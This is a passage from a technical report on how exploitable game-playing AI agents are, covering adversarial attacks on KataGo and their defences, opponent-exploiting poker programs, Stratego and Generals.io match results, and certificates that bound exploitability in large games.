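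| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic attack with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Last adversary in the sequence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Last adversary in the sequence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separate adversary, early start | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separate adversary, late start | 512 | 91% | 9% |
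| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

### Training on attack positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, added the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found new examples. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

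KataGo kept training on these positions, and Tseng and colleagues attacked its December 2023 network. One of their adversaries found the gift attack, which involves no ring. KataGo plays a move that lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently to capture one back. But the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture, and a dead adversary group comes back to life. KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids, and the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule.

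In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack. This worked well against those two adversaries. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's fell from 91% to zero at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had beaten KataGo's May 2023 network and trained it against the May 2024 network for 293 GPU-days, 0.7% of the compute used to train that network. The new adversary builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits, and its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped because further training had become expensive.

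The adversary won 56% of its games, even though its network has about 1 million parameters to KataGo's 26 million and KataGo searched more than 100 times as far. It could win only because KataGo blunders badly in one kind of position. That weakness is more serious than the win rate suggests, since a 56% win rate proves an exploitability of only 0.12. Tseng and colleagues didn't test the larger type of network that KataGo began releasing in May 2024.

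### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In the second defence, the researchers started from the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. They trained the defender until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new defender, and repeated this nine times. During defence training, the defender played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

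This population method is roughly related to PSRO. Each round adds one adversary, trained as an approximate best response to the current defender. The defender's training data keeps the games against all earlier adversaries. Unlike PSRO, the method never computes an equilibrium mixture over the population of adversaries. It would converge if a new adversary could no longer gain anything.

| Round | Defender's GPU-days | Adversary's GPU-days | Most visits the adversary trained against |
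|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. Learning to beat a known adversary takes little compute, so nearly all of the compute goes into finding the next weakness. This limits how many rounds anyone can run, but we can't infer from this how many rounds the procedure needs.

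The last column gives some evidence that attacks became harder. The first two adversaries reached 1,024 visits after 238 and 439 GPU-days, while the fifth reached only 32 after 862. However, the researchers estimate that a poor training schedule wasted 420 GPU-days in round 4. They also doubt that the defenders from rounds 5, 6 and 8 were especially robust, because the final adversary beat every defender in the sequence, even at 4,096 visits. The adversaries in those rounds may have got stuck.

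With at least 16 visits, each defender in the sequence typically beat all the earlier adversaries, and the adversaries usually beat the earlier defenders, so the sequence didn't cycle like naive self-play in rock-paper-scissors. It was closer to Zhang and Sandholm's number-choosing game, where each best response is only one step above the last. Every adversary used a cyclic attack, varying the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. To a human player these are versions of one attack with the same defence, but the defenders had to learn to counter them nearly one at a time.

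The final defender gained some robustness. Two adversaries trained separately, without access to the intermediate defenders, beat it easily at 512 visits but won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096. The last adversary in the sequence did much better at high search, winning 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A copy of the defender would win more than that, so the result puts no lower bound above zero on exploitability, but it still means that a small network with a degenerate strategy often beats a superhuman program. The defence also weakened ordinary play, as the original KataGo network won 66% of its games against the defended one at 4,096 visits each.

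### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, so distant parts of the board influence each other only indirectly. A vision transformer can relate any two parts of the board within a single layer. If the ring attack works because KataGo evaluates groups too locally, a transformer might resist it.

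Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch by self-play, using an estimated 563 GPU-days. It reached ninth place on KGS, an online Go server where bots hold most of the top ranks, and won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. This low rate isn't a sign that the transformer is safer, because the adversary had trained only against KataGo and did almost as badly against other convolutional programs, winning 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

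After 409 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. The 467% compute figure in the table is high mainly because this agent took so little compute to train. The extra training alone used about 73% as much compute as training the agent, so the attack took much more compute relative to its target than the attacks on KataGo did. A convolutional agent that the researchers trained the same way was also highly vulnerable to this adversary, so the attack isn't specific to transformers.

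### How hard the attacks are to copy by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on both research teams, learned the original attack from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games on KGS against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran. He also beat it once after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would almost certainly beat anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when each used 100,000 visits. Other players have used cyclic attacks against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

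His later attempts show how much each defence had raised the difficulty for a human:

- He could make the gift attack work against the December 2023 network at 1 visit, but failed several times at 256 and 512.
- The cyclic attack built for the December 2023 network took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits.
- The bigger ring, designed for the May 2024 network, beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.
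- The transformer was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits.

The order of difficulty comes from one expert who already knew what to look for, so it is only suggestive. The bigger ring is still striking, because training on attack positions had made one version of the attack hard for him to carry out but left a simpler one available.

### Competing explanations for the blind spot

Wu suggested that a convolutional network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. The transformer result is evidence against this being the whole explanation, as is a position that the researchers built by hand on an 11×11 board, where distances are short. Black is winning in that position, but the transformer at 512 visits gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. Swapping one stone to break the ring cut this to 1.7%. Tseng and colleagues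 don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would avoid the error. They mention ResTNet, a convolutional-transformer hybrid that another team developed in 2024. On positions from the original attack, it was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. An agent that only plays copies of itself faces opponents with the same habits, and if neither side attacks rings, neither learns that rings are vulnerable. Self-play in small games has the same problem with unvisited positions. Two findings fit this explanation. Both the transformer and the convolutional agent became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger through self-play. Including a tiny share of attack positions in KataGo's training was also enough to stop that adversary.

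Missing examples can't fully explain the losses, because the defenders in the nine-round experiment played 18% of their games against ring-building adversaries and still lost to the next variant. The networks seem to learn particular rings without learning the general rule that a ring can die. The final adversary from that experiment also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo network, which it had never trained against, so two different programmes of adversarial training had left some of the same weakness.

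Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside KataGo by comparing its network's activity on a ring position and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Adversarial training changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This locates part of the error but doesn't explain why the correction doesn't generalize to other rings.

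Search doesn't prevent these losses because the same network that misjudges the ring also guides which moves KataGo examines. The fatal mistake can come many moves before the capture, and until then the network rates the position as won. The gift attack supports this explanation because its damage follows within a few moves, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits.

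If self-play is the main cause, a method that trains against a wider range of opponents might do better. Both research teams suggest PSRO and the regularized method behind DeepMind's Stratego program, and Wang and colleagues also suggest leagues like AlphaStar's. A league or PSRO would fix the ring weakness only if its own exploiters found it. The original adversary needed hundreds of GPU-days and a carefully graded series of opponents to find it, even against a fixed target.

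## Do exploitable agents lose to ordinary opponents?

An agent can be highly exploitable and still beat nearly everyone it meets, so exploitability can overstate how weak it is in practice. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its public Dota 2 games, which is compatible with almost any level of exploitability. The adversary that found the cyclic attack on KataGo trained for 2,223 GPU-days and could query KataGo's network, and most opponents have neither that much compute nor that access. But they can still discover a weakness by playing. Whether they do depends on their goals, what they can see, and how many games they get.

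### Why a near-perfect opponent wins so little

Even an opponent that makes almost no mistakes may not reveal how exploitable an agent is. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues had a CFR+ strategy with an exploitability of about 0.00001 play their A2C agent, whose NashConv was 4.78. The CFR+ strategy won only 0.72 per hand, about 30% of what a best response would have won.

An equilibrium strategy wins much less than it could against a flawed opponent because it makes the opponent's reasonable options equally good. The opponent can't gain by switching between them, but also loses nothing by choosing them in the wrong proportions.

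*AlphaExploitem* gives an example from Kuhn poker, where each player puts in one chip before the deal and a bet is one more chip. One of its test opponents, the "nit", bets and calls only with the king. Suppose the nit has checked with a queen and faces a bet. An equilibrium opponent bets here with every king and a third of its jacks, so the bet is a bluff a quarter of the time. Calling wins 2 chips a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise, an average loss of 1. Folding also loses 1, so the nit loses nothing extra by refusing to call. Its other habits lose nothing extra either. Averaged over the two seats, the equilibrium strategy exactly breaks even against the nit.

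A best response to the nit wins 0.25 chips per hand, averaged over both seats. Acting second, it folds when the nit bets and bets when the nit checks. The nit then folds its jacks and queens, so the best response wins one chip in two thirds of the hands and loses one in the rest, an average of 1/3. Acting first, it wins an average of 1/6.

The table shows the same comparison for some of the paper's Leduc opponents, in chips per hand.

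| Opponent | Lost to an equilibrium strategy | Lost to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Nit (folds most weak hands) | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Maniac (almost always raises) | 0.37 | 2.37 |
| Folder (almost always folds) | 0.58 | 1.09 |
| Pair bluffer (usually bets without a pair and checks with one) | 0.59 | 3.21 |
| Calling station (always calls) | 0.64 | 1.47 |

(The paper labels the last column as both chips and big blinds, but its figure for a random player matches the known exploitability in chips.)

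The calling station does worst in matches against the equilibrium strategy, and the maniac is among the best. But the maniac is much more exploitable than the calling station, and the pair bluffer is the most exploitable of all. Match results and exploitability disagreed in the same way for the competition poker programs.

### Levels of access

Exploiters have had very different amounts of information about their targets.

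| Access | What the exploiter gets | Weaknesses found this way |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | The agent's action probabilities for every hand it might hold | The losses of no-limit poker bots to local best response |
| Network queries | The network's output for any position, but not its weights | KataGo's passing error and the cyclic attack |
| Unlimited games | As many games as it wants against a frozen copy | The Atari Boxing agent that hid in a corner |
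| A few games | Tens of games, perhaps with replays | AlphaStar's losses to cannon rushes |
| Transfer | Games against a similar agent, or records of them | Human wins with the cyclic attack against Leela Zero |

Computing the exact exploitability of limit hold'em programs also required the full policy. A person playing a bot never sees its probabilities, so the size of the bots' losses to local best response is a poor guide to what a person would win. A person may still be able to find some of the underlying errors. A player who made the same unusual bet many times could discover that a bot misjudges unusual bet sizes.

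Using an exploit can take much less access to the agent than finding it. A Go expert repeated the cyclic attack by hand. Keeping an agent's network private is therefore weak protection if a similar agent is public. But exploits don't always transfer between agents, and the unmodified adversary rarely beat Leela Zero.

With a few games, the main obstacle is luck. Suppose a player of a game without draws has found a strategy that wins 60% of the time against an agent that would otherwise win half. For the result to stand out from chance at the 95% level used earlier for Cepheus, the player needs about

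$$\left(\frac{1.64\times 0.5}{0.1}\right)^2\approx 67\ \text{games}$$

A player needs that many games to confirm one idea and more to try several, but only a handful to spot an exploit that wins nearly every time.

### Programs that learn an opponent's habits

Two Leduc poker programs from 2026 look for weaknesses using only the record of earlier hands, which puts them at the "few games" level.

*AlphaExploitem* uses one small transformer to summarize each finished hand and another to combine the summaries for the network that chooses the next action. The program trained in sessions of 100 hands against a league of its strongest past versions, a wider set of older copies, and eight flawed scripted players. The researchers then tested it on those eight players and on twelve it had not trained against.

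| Strategy | Eight familiar opponents | Twelve new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| *AlphaExploitem*, history hidden | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| *AlphaExploitem* | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best response (average over the pool) | 1.53 | 1.92 |

With the history, the program won roughly 70% of the available amount from familiar opponents and 60% from new ones. These averages include the early hands of each session, when the program had almost no data on its opponent. A hundred hands were clearly enough to find large weaknesses, but we can't tell from session averages how many hands the program needed.

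The test was easy because every Leduc opponent could be exploited for at least half a chip per hand, and the new opponents were variations on styles from training, such as a milder version of the maniac. The program may have been recognizing a familiar type of player, which is much easier than finding an unfamiliar flaw in a strong one.

*StratFormer* faced opponents closer to perfect play. They followed an equilibrium strategy shifted towards more calling, folding or raising, but only where the equilibrium already mixed between actions. The program's transformer can take in about 375 hands, along with running counts of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation. The program first played the equilibrium strategy while learning to predict its opponents' actions. It then learned to imitate the exact best response to each of 50 training opponents, staying closer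 to the equilibrium against those with little to exploit. Training therefore used full access to the opponents' strategies, but at test time the program saw only how its opponents played.

Against twelve held-out opponents, *StratFormer* won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy did. Most of that came from a gain of 0.821 against one extreme maniac, and the average gain against the other eleven was only about 0.04. It did worse than the equilibrium strategy against each of the three least exploitable opponents, with a shortfall of 0.171 against one that called too often. The smallest of the three shortfalls is within the margin of error. Against an equilibrium player, it lost 0.050 per hand more than the equilibrium strategy did. So when an opponent's errors were small, adapting to its play gained little and sometimes did worse than not adapting.

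### Stratego: judging agents by matches

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. An army can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, too many for an exploiter to track the probability of each one. Researchers have judged Stratego agents almost entirely by their match results.

McAleer and colleagues tested Pipeline PSRO, a version of PSRO that trains several best responses in parallel, on Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces per side. After 820,000 games, it beat four existing programs 71% of the time on average. Earlier Barrage programs couldn't beat even intermediate human players, so beating them is not strong evidence of skill. They also report that each new best response won less from the population as training went on. The population may have become harder to exploit, or the learners may have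 failed to find its weaknesses in the time they had.

DeepMind's DeepNash played full Stratego using R-NaD, the method with a moving reference. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as converging to an approximate equilibrium, but they call estimating a best response during training intractable in Stratego. In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online games site Gravon and placed third in its rankings. A former world champion on the team helped find weaknesses in successive versions, so the agent faced some targeted testing during development.

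Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the Gravon result is weak evidence about exploitability, because most strong players had left the site and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. Those opponents had no reason to look for a weakness or to repeat a trick that had worked. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, Ataraxos, but DeepNash's later results support their view. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

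Ataraxos combines self-play with a search before each move, and its training cost less than $8,000. Both programs played the same five older bots.

| Opponent | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Asmodeus | 99.7% | 99% |
| Celsius | 98.2% | 98% |
| Celsius1.1 | 97.9% | 97% |
| PeternLewis | 99.9% | 98% |
| Vixen | 100% | 99% |
| World championship attendees | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

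Ataraxos and DeepNash had similar results against the bots, with DeepNash doing slightly better against all five. Ataraxos did much better against people, though the attendees it played may have differed in strength from those DeepNash played. The two programs never played each other, because DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works.

Ataraxos also faced a harder test than DeepNash did on Gravon. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played it 20 times over three weeks. He knew it would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee. He won one game, drew four and lost 15.

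In Barrage, Niemeijer, a top player, played 50 games against a version of the agent without search, winning 21, losing 26 and drawing 3. He then played 50 against the version with search, which arranged its pieces in the same way, winning 14, losing 31 and drawing 5. So 50 games of practice against a similar version didn't lead him to a winning counter-strategy. But search made the second version stronger, which could have hidden any benefit from what he had learned.

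No human came out ahead in these series, so they don't establish a lower bound on exploitability above zero. They make an easily found weakness unlikely, but a weakness like KataGo's would probably go unnoticed in 100 games against one person. Sokota and colleagues noticed during development that reducing the regularization too quickly often made the agent easy to exploit. The match results can't show how much of that problem remains in the final version.

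Results are similar in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first of these series, at 256 games, gave the human more time to find a weakness than any of the Stratego matches did. The final score doesn't show whether the human's results improved during the series, which would be a sign that the player had started to find a weakness.

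### Three or more players

With more than two players, even an exact equilibrium strategy can lose to ordinary opponents. Suppose three players each secretly choose heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player pays each of them 1. If all three match, nobody pays.

If all three players flip fair coins, they are in equilibrium and each averages zero. But if two of them always choose heads, the one who keeps flipping a coin is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per game on average, even if the other two never agreed to play that way. Everyone choosing heads is also an equilibrium, as is everyone choosing tails. A player who always chooses tails against two who always choose heads therefore loses 2 every game, although all three are playing equilibrium strategies.

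In a three-player equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but a player can still do worse if the other two both change or if each player plays a strategy from a different equilibrium. In the coin game, the best average result a player can guarantee against any two opponents is a loss of 1, compared with zero in the coin-flipping equilibrium. NashConv, the sum of what each player would gain by deviating alone, can still be computed, but a NashConv of zero doesn't limit a player's losses.

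*AlphaExploitem* lists Pluribus, a multiplayer poker program, among the programs that approximate an equilibrium, and says that an equilibrium strategy never loses on average against any opponent. That is true of two-player poker when the players alternate seats, but it doesn't extend to games with three or more players.

Dou dizhu, in which two "peasants" play against a "landlord", is a partial exception because the peasants have the same goal and can count as one player. Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos in this game with a single agent playing both peasants, each seeing only its own cards. A guarantee for the peasants as a team would hold only while both follow matching strategies, so it might not hold for a peasant paired with a stranger.

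## Can low exploitability be proved in a game too large to solve?

Because an upper bound on exploitability has to hold against every possible opponent, no number of failed exploiters can establish one.

*Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) describes a game that shows how badly a failed search can mislead. The rules contain a secret string of zeros and ones. Player 1 picks a string one digit at a time and wins if it matches the secret. Otherwise, player 2 decides who wins.

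Suppose the string has 60 binary digits, and an agent always picks the same wrong string when it moves first and always awards itself the win when it moves second. Exploiters that move second win every game. Exploiters that move first lose every game unless one finds the right string out of about 10¹⁸, and the chance of finding it in a billion different attempts is about one in a billion. The exploiters' average score over the two seats is therefore almost certainly zero. A best response uses the right string and wins from both seats, so the agent's exploitability is 1, the maximum. Holeček and Lisý's check for failed searches would not detect this, because the exploiters score exactly as well as copies of the agent would.

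Computing an exact best response to an agent would show whether its exploitability is low, but the calculation has to cover every position an opponent could steer the game to. For no-limit hold'em, a machine that handled 10¹⁸ decision points a second would need 10¹⁴² seconds.

### Certificates

A certificate proves an upper limit on exploitability without a search of the whole game. It consists of a partly expanded game tree, limits on the payoffs in the unexplored branches, and a pair of strategies for the expanded part. These payoff limits often follow from the rules. In Goofspiel, for example, a player who leads by 6 points with prizes worth 5 still to come will finish between 1 and 11 points ahead.

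Suppose player 1 has two opening moves. The left move leads to a position that a computer has solved, worth 0.2 to player 1. Nobody has explored what follows the right move, but no outcome there gives player 1 more than 0.3. Player 1 moves left, and both players then follow the solution. Player 2 can't gain by changing strategy, because player 1's strategy guarantees 0.2. Player 1 could gain at most 0.1, by moving right and getting 0.3. NashConv is therefore at most 0.1 and exploitability at most 0.05, whatever player 2 would do after the right move.

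Suppose further search finds a reply for player 2 that holds player 1 to 0.2 after the right move. Once player 2's strategy includes that reply, neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the pair is an equilibrium. Proving this doesn't require finding the exact value of the right move or examining player 2's other replies.

In general, let $\overline{u}_1$ be player 1's average payoff if every unexplored branch pays its upper limit, and $\underline{u}_1$ the payoff if every branch pays its lower limit. Then

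$$\text{NashConv}(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\pi_1'}\overline{u}_1(\pi_1',\pi_2)\;-\;\min_{\pi_2'}\underline{u}_1(\pi_1,\pi_2')$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.3 − 0.2. Checking a certificate takes time proportional to the size of the explored part, however large the rest of the game is. The guarantee holds whatever the strategies do outside the explored part.

Zhang and Sandholm find certificates with a loop:

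1. Start with only the opening position.
2. Solve the explored part twice, once with every unexplored branch at its upper limit and once with every branch at its lower limit.
3. Give each player the strategy from the solution that assumes the worst for that player. The difference between the two solutions' values is the proven limit on NashConv.
4. If the limit is still too high, work out what the players would do if each assumed the best about the unexplored branches. Expand the branches that this play reaches, and return to step 2.

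In the example, a hopeful player 1 would move right, so the loop explores the right move next.

### Which games have small certificates

Certificates are most efficient in games without hidden information or chance. Chess programs have long used alpha-beta pruning, which skips replies that can't change the result, and Schmid describes the strategy it produces as a small certificate. If every position offers the same number of moves and the game has $N$ possible endings, a certificate needs only about $\sqrt N$ of them in the best case, because it has to cover every move by the opponent but only one reply to each. That is still too many for Go, where the square root of the 10¹⁷⁰ decision points is 10⁸⁵.

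When both players move once, without seeing the other's choice, an approximate certificate also needs only about $\sqrt N$ entries, times a factor that grows as the required accuracy tightens. An exact certificate can need the whole game. For example, the only equilibrium of seven-move rock-paper-scissors uses every move, so an exact certificate must include them all.

Zhang and Sandholm prove that some games with hidden information have no small certificate, even an approximate one. Their example is matching pennies played over many rounds, where player 2 learns player 1's choice after each round but player 1 never learns player 2's. To avoid losing, player 1 has to stay almost completely unpredictable, spreading play over nearly all possible sequences. If a certificate omits much of the tree, player 2 can choose at random and will often end up in the omitted part, where the payoffs are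 still uncertain. With 25 rounds, the game has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) endings. By the constants in the proof, a certificate that limits each player's possible gain to 0.01 must contain at least 2⁴⁰ (about 10¹²) of them, far more than the square root of the game's size, which is about 34 million.

The results in common test games fall between these extremes. The table shows how much of each game the loop explored before it proved an exact equilibrium, and how much remained after the researchers removed positions the proof didn't need.

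| Game | Positions | Explored | After trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-card Goofspiel, second player sees the first bid | 2.0 million | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Limit Leduc with 13 ranks | 3.6 million | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| Six-card Goofspiel, secret bids | 2.0 million | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Five-card Goofspiel, secret bids, prizes in random order | 8.5 million | 21.7% | 16.3% |

Their Leduc game puts no cap on the number of raises, so its tree is infinite and its payoffs are unbounded. The loop solved the game exactly without expanding any position beyond 12 consecutive raises. The size in the table counts only positions within that limit.

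The explored share fell slowly as the games grew. From five-card to six-card Goofspiel with secret bids, the game grew 36-fold and the certificate 23-fold, so the certificate grew roughly as $N^{0.88}$, where $N$ is the size of the game. If that rate held for a tree with 10¹⁶⁰ positions, the certificate would need about 10¹⁴¹. Two small games are too few for a reliable extrapolation, and a better search might find much smaller certificates. But a certificate that covers 10% of a small game doesn't imply that a feasible one exists for hold'em.

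Finding a certificate can be hard even when a small one exists. In the secret-string game, the smallest certificate is the single line of play that spells out the string, and no algorithm can find it without trying a large share of the strings. In an ordinary game, good guesses about where to look would help, but an algorithm is not guaranteed to have them.

### When only a simulator is available

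The loop requires the ability to jump to any position and the odds of every chance event. War games and financial simulations often provide neither, so the computer has to estimate the odds from samples.

Zhang and Sandholm calculate how many samples are enough to estimate the average payoff of every pair of strategies at once. Write $\varepsilon$ for the allowed error as a fraction of the payoff range, $\delta$ for the chance of failure, $N$ for the number of positions, and $D$ for the largest number of endings that chance alone can produce once both players have fixed deterministic strategies. The number of samples is

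$$\frac{D^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

Standard Leduc has 120 possible deals and 9,457 states. If the odds of the deal were unknown, estimating every payoff to within 1% of the payoff range with 95% confidence would take about 920 million samples by this formula. Estimating the payoff of one fixed pair of strategies to the same accuracy takes only about 18,000 games. The first estimate needs far more samples because it has to be valid for every possible opponent.

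The formula uses the size of the explored tree, so it works together with a certificate, but in principle one must draw new samples whenever the tree grows. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020), Zhang and Sandholm's follow-up, removes that restriction with confidence sequences, error limits that stay valid however often one checks them. It also drops the other strong assumptions. The simulator only has to play games from start to finish, and a regret-minimizing algorithm replaces the repeated exact solutions. The resulting certificate holds with high probability.

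The method's bound on exploitability shrinks slowly, at best in proportion to $\sqrt{\log t/t}$ after $t$ games, so a bound ten times tighter takes more than a hundred times as many games. In tests on four-card Goofspiel and 13-rank Leduc, the method gave useful guarantees after exploring only a small part of each game tree. Both games are small enough to solve exactly, so the tests are evidence that the method works, but not that it would give a useful bound in a game like StarCraft.

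### What the regret guarantee is worth

CFR comes with its own upper bound on exploitability, because NashConv can't exceed the sum of the two players' average regrets. The standard worst-case limit on those regrets allows each information set to accumulate regret of at most $\Delta\sqrt{AT}$ after $T$ passes, where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs and $A$ the number of actions. Adding over all $|I|$ information sets and dividing by $T$ gives

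$$\text{NashConv}\;\le\;\frac{\Delta\,|I|\,\sqrt{A}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Abrupt Dark Hex has 27.3 million information sets, payoffs from −1 to 1 and up to nine actions. After 512 passes, CFR's regret bound guarantees only that NashConv is below about 7 million, although NashConv can't exceed 2 in this game. Rudolph and colleagues measured CFR's exploitability after those passes at 0.0296. CFR would need on the order of 10¹⁹ passes for the bound to guarantee a result that good.

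The formula is so loose because it adds up the worst case at every information set, as if play reached all of them and learning went as badly as possible at each. Adding up the regrets a solver recorded gives a much tighter bound. But a solver that can traverse the whole game can usually also compute an exact best response, as researchers did for Cepheus, which makes a bound unnecessary.

Sampling versions of CFR avoid full passes over the game tree, but Zhang and Sandholm note that the regret guarantees for these versions are vacuous until the algorithm has touched at least as many information sets as the game contains. No-limit hold'em has too many information sets for the guarantees to give a useful bound.

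### DeepStack's bound

Moravčík and colleagues prove that the exploitability of DeepStack's method, which solves part of the hand again at every decision, is less than

$$k_1\varepsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of CFR iterations in each solution, and $\varepsilon$ limits the error of the neural network that estimates values where the look-ahead stops. It isn't an average error. For any position the network might evaluate, the errors for all the hands the opponent could hold must add up to no more than $\varepsilon$. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game, and the supplement to the paper spells them out. After $d$ solutions in a hand, exploitability is at most

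$$\frac{(d+1)\,k}{\sqrt{T}}+(2d+1)\,j\,\varepsilon$$

where $k$ is the payoff range times the number of information sets in the look-ahead times $\sqrt{A}$, and $j$ is the number of places where the network takes over.

The formula is reassuring because errors add up from one decision to the next instead of multiplying. More computation shrinks the first term, and a better network shrinks the second.

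The constants make the bound too loose to be useful for DeepStack. DeepStack played with stacks of 200 big blinds, so payoffs range over 400 big blinds. Before the flop, a player can hold 1,326 different hands. Even if each hand had only one decision with three actions, $k$ would be about 919,000. With four solutions in a hand and DeepStack's 1,000 iterations, the first term alone is about 145,000 big blinds per hand, while the most DeepStack can lose is 200.

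The look-ahead from the start of the hand ends at 22,100 possible flops, so $j$ in the second term is at least 22,100. Folding every hand loses 0.75 big blinds, and to keep the term below that, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below four millionths of a big blind. The flop network's average loss on test positions was 0.034 of the pot, which holds at least two big blinds at that stage. The theorem's $\varepsilon$ is a worst-case total over all hands, so it is likely to be larger than this average. The network would have to be at least thousands of times more accurate before the theorem gave a meaningful limit.

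The program that played the professionals departs from the theorem's assumptions in other ways besides its short list of bet sizes. It limits the opponent's earnings using values from its own self-play, although the proof requires values from a best response. When it acts first in a new betting round, it also relies on a guess about the opponent's hand, and the guarantee no longer holds if that guess is wrong.

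Moravčík and colleagues used self-play values because, in early tests on smaller games, these values generally produced less exploitable strategies than best-response values did. In one final-round poker situation where they could measure exploitability, it fell to a low level as the number of iterations grew. This is good evidence that re-solving works well locally, but it doesn't put an upper bound on the exploitability of the whole program.

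### Safe subgame solving

A program can also start from a complete strategy, often called a blueprint, and solve part of the game again during play. Safe subgame solving does this while limiting what the opponent can earn with each possible hand, as DeepStack does.

The guarantee has a simple form. Let $\varepsilon_O$ be the exploitability of the blueprint and $\varepsilon_S$ the error in solving the new part. For each of the opponent's hands, let $w$ be the limit the program uses and $b$ what a best response would earn against the blueprint. Then the lemmas that Moravčík and colleagues prove imply that the new strategy's exploitability is at most

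$$\varepsilon_O+\varepsilon_S+\sum_{\text{hands}}|w-b|$$

Suppose the opponent could hold three hands, worth 1.0, 0.5 and −0.2 to a best responder, and the program uses limits of 1.1, 0.4 and −0.2. The limits are off by a total of 0.2, so exploitability can rise by at most 0.2 plus the solving error. A limit that is too high lets the opponent earn more than before. A limit that is too low may be impossible to meet, and the solver may give up too much to the opponent's other hands in trying to meet it.

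If the limits and the solution are exact, solving again never makes the program more exploitable than its blueprint. But the bound starts from the blueprint's own exploitability, $\varepsilon_O$, which nobody can compute in no-limit hold'em. For an abstract-game blueprint like those in the competition bots, $\varepsilon_O$ could be several thousand mbb/h. Solving again might remove most of that loss, but it is guaranteed only not to add to it.

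*Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to games with more than two players and computes a certificate for each change to the strategy. In a test on small three-player games, the certificates flagged all 19 harmful changes among 162. A version that omitted one term of the bound held on those 162 changes but failed on a further set of 150, so passing such a test does not prove that a bound is sound.

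The certificate uses only the part of the game that changed, which would be a great advantage in a large game. In the small test games, it took about 1.5 times as long on a typical change as a direct calculation that reused earlier results. Like its two-player counterparts, it bounds the effect of a change but not the exploitability of the original strategy.

### Bounds for strategies that are already trained

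Most of the methods so far produce their own strategy along with the guarantee. A trained agent already has a strategy, so the proof has to apply to that one. Economists who study learned bidding and pricing have the same problem and have made some progress in games with few decisions.

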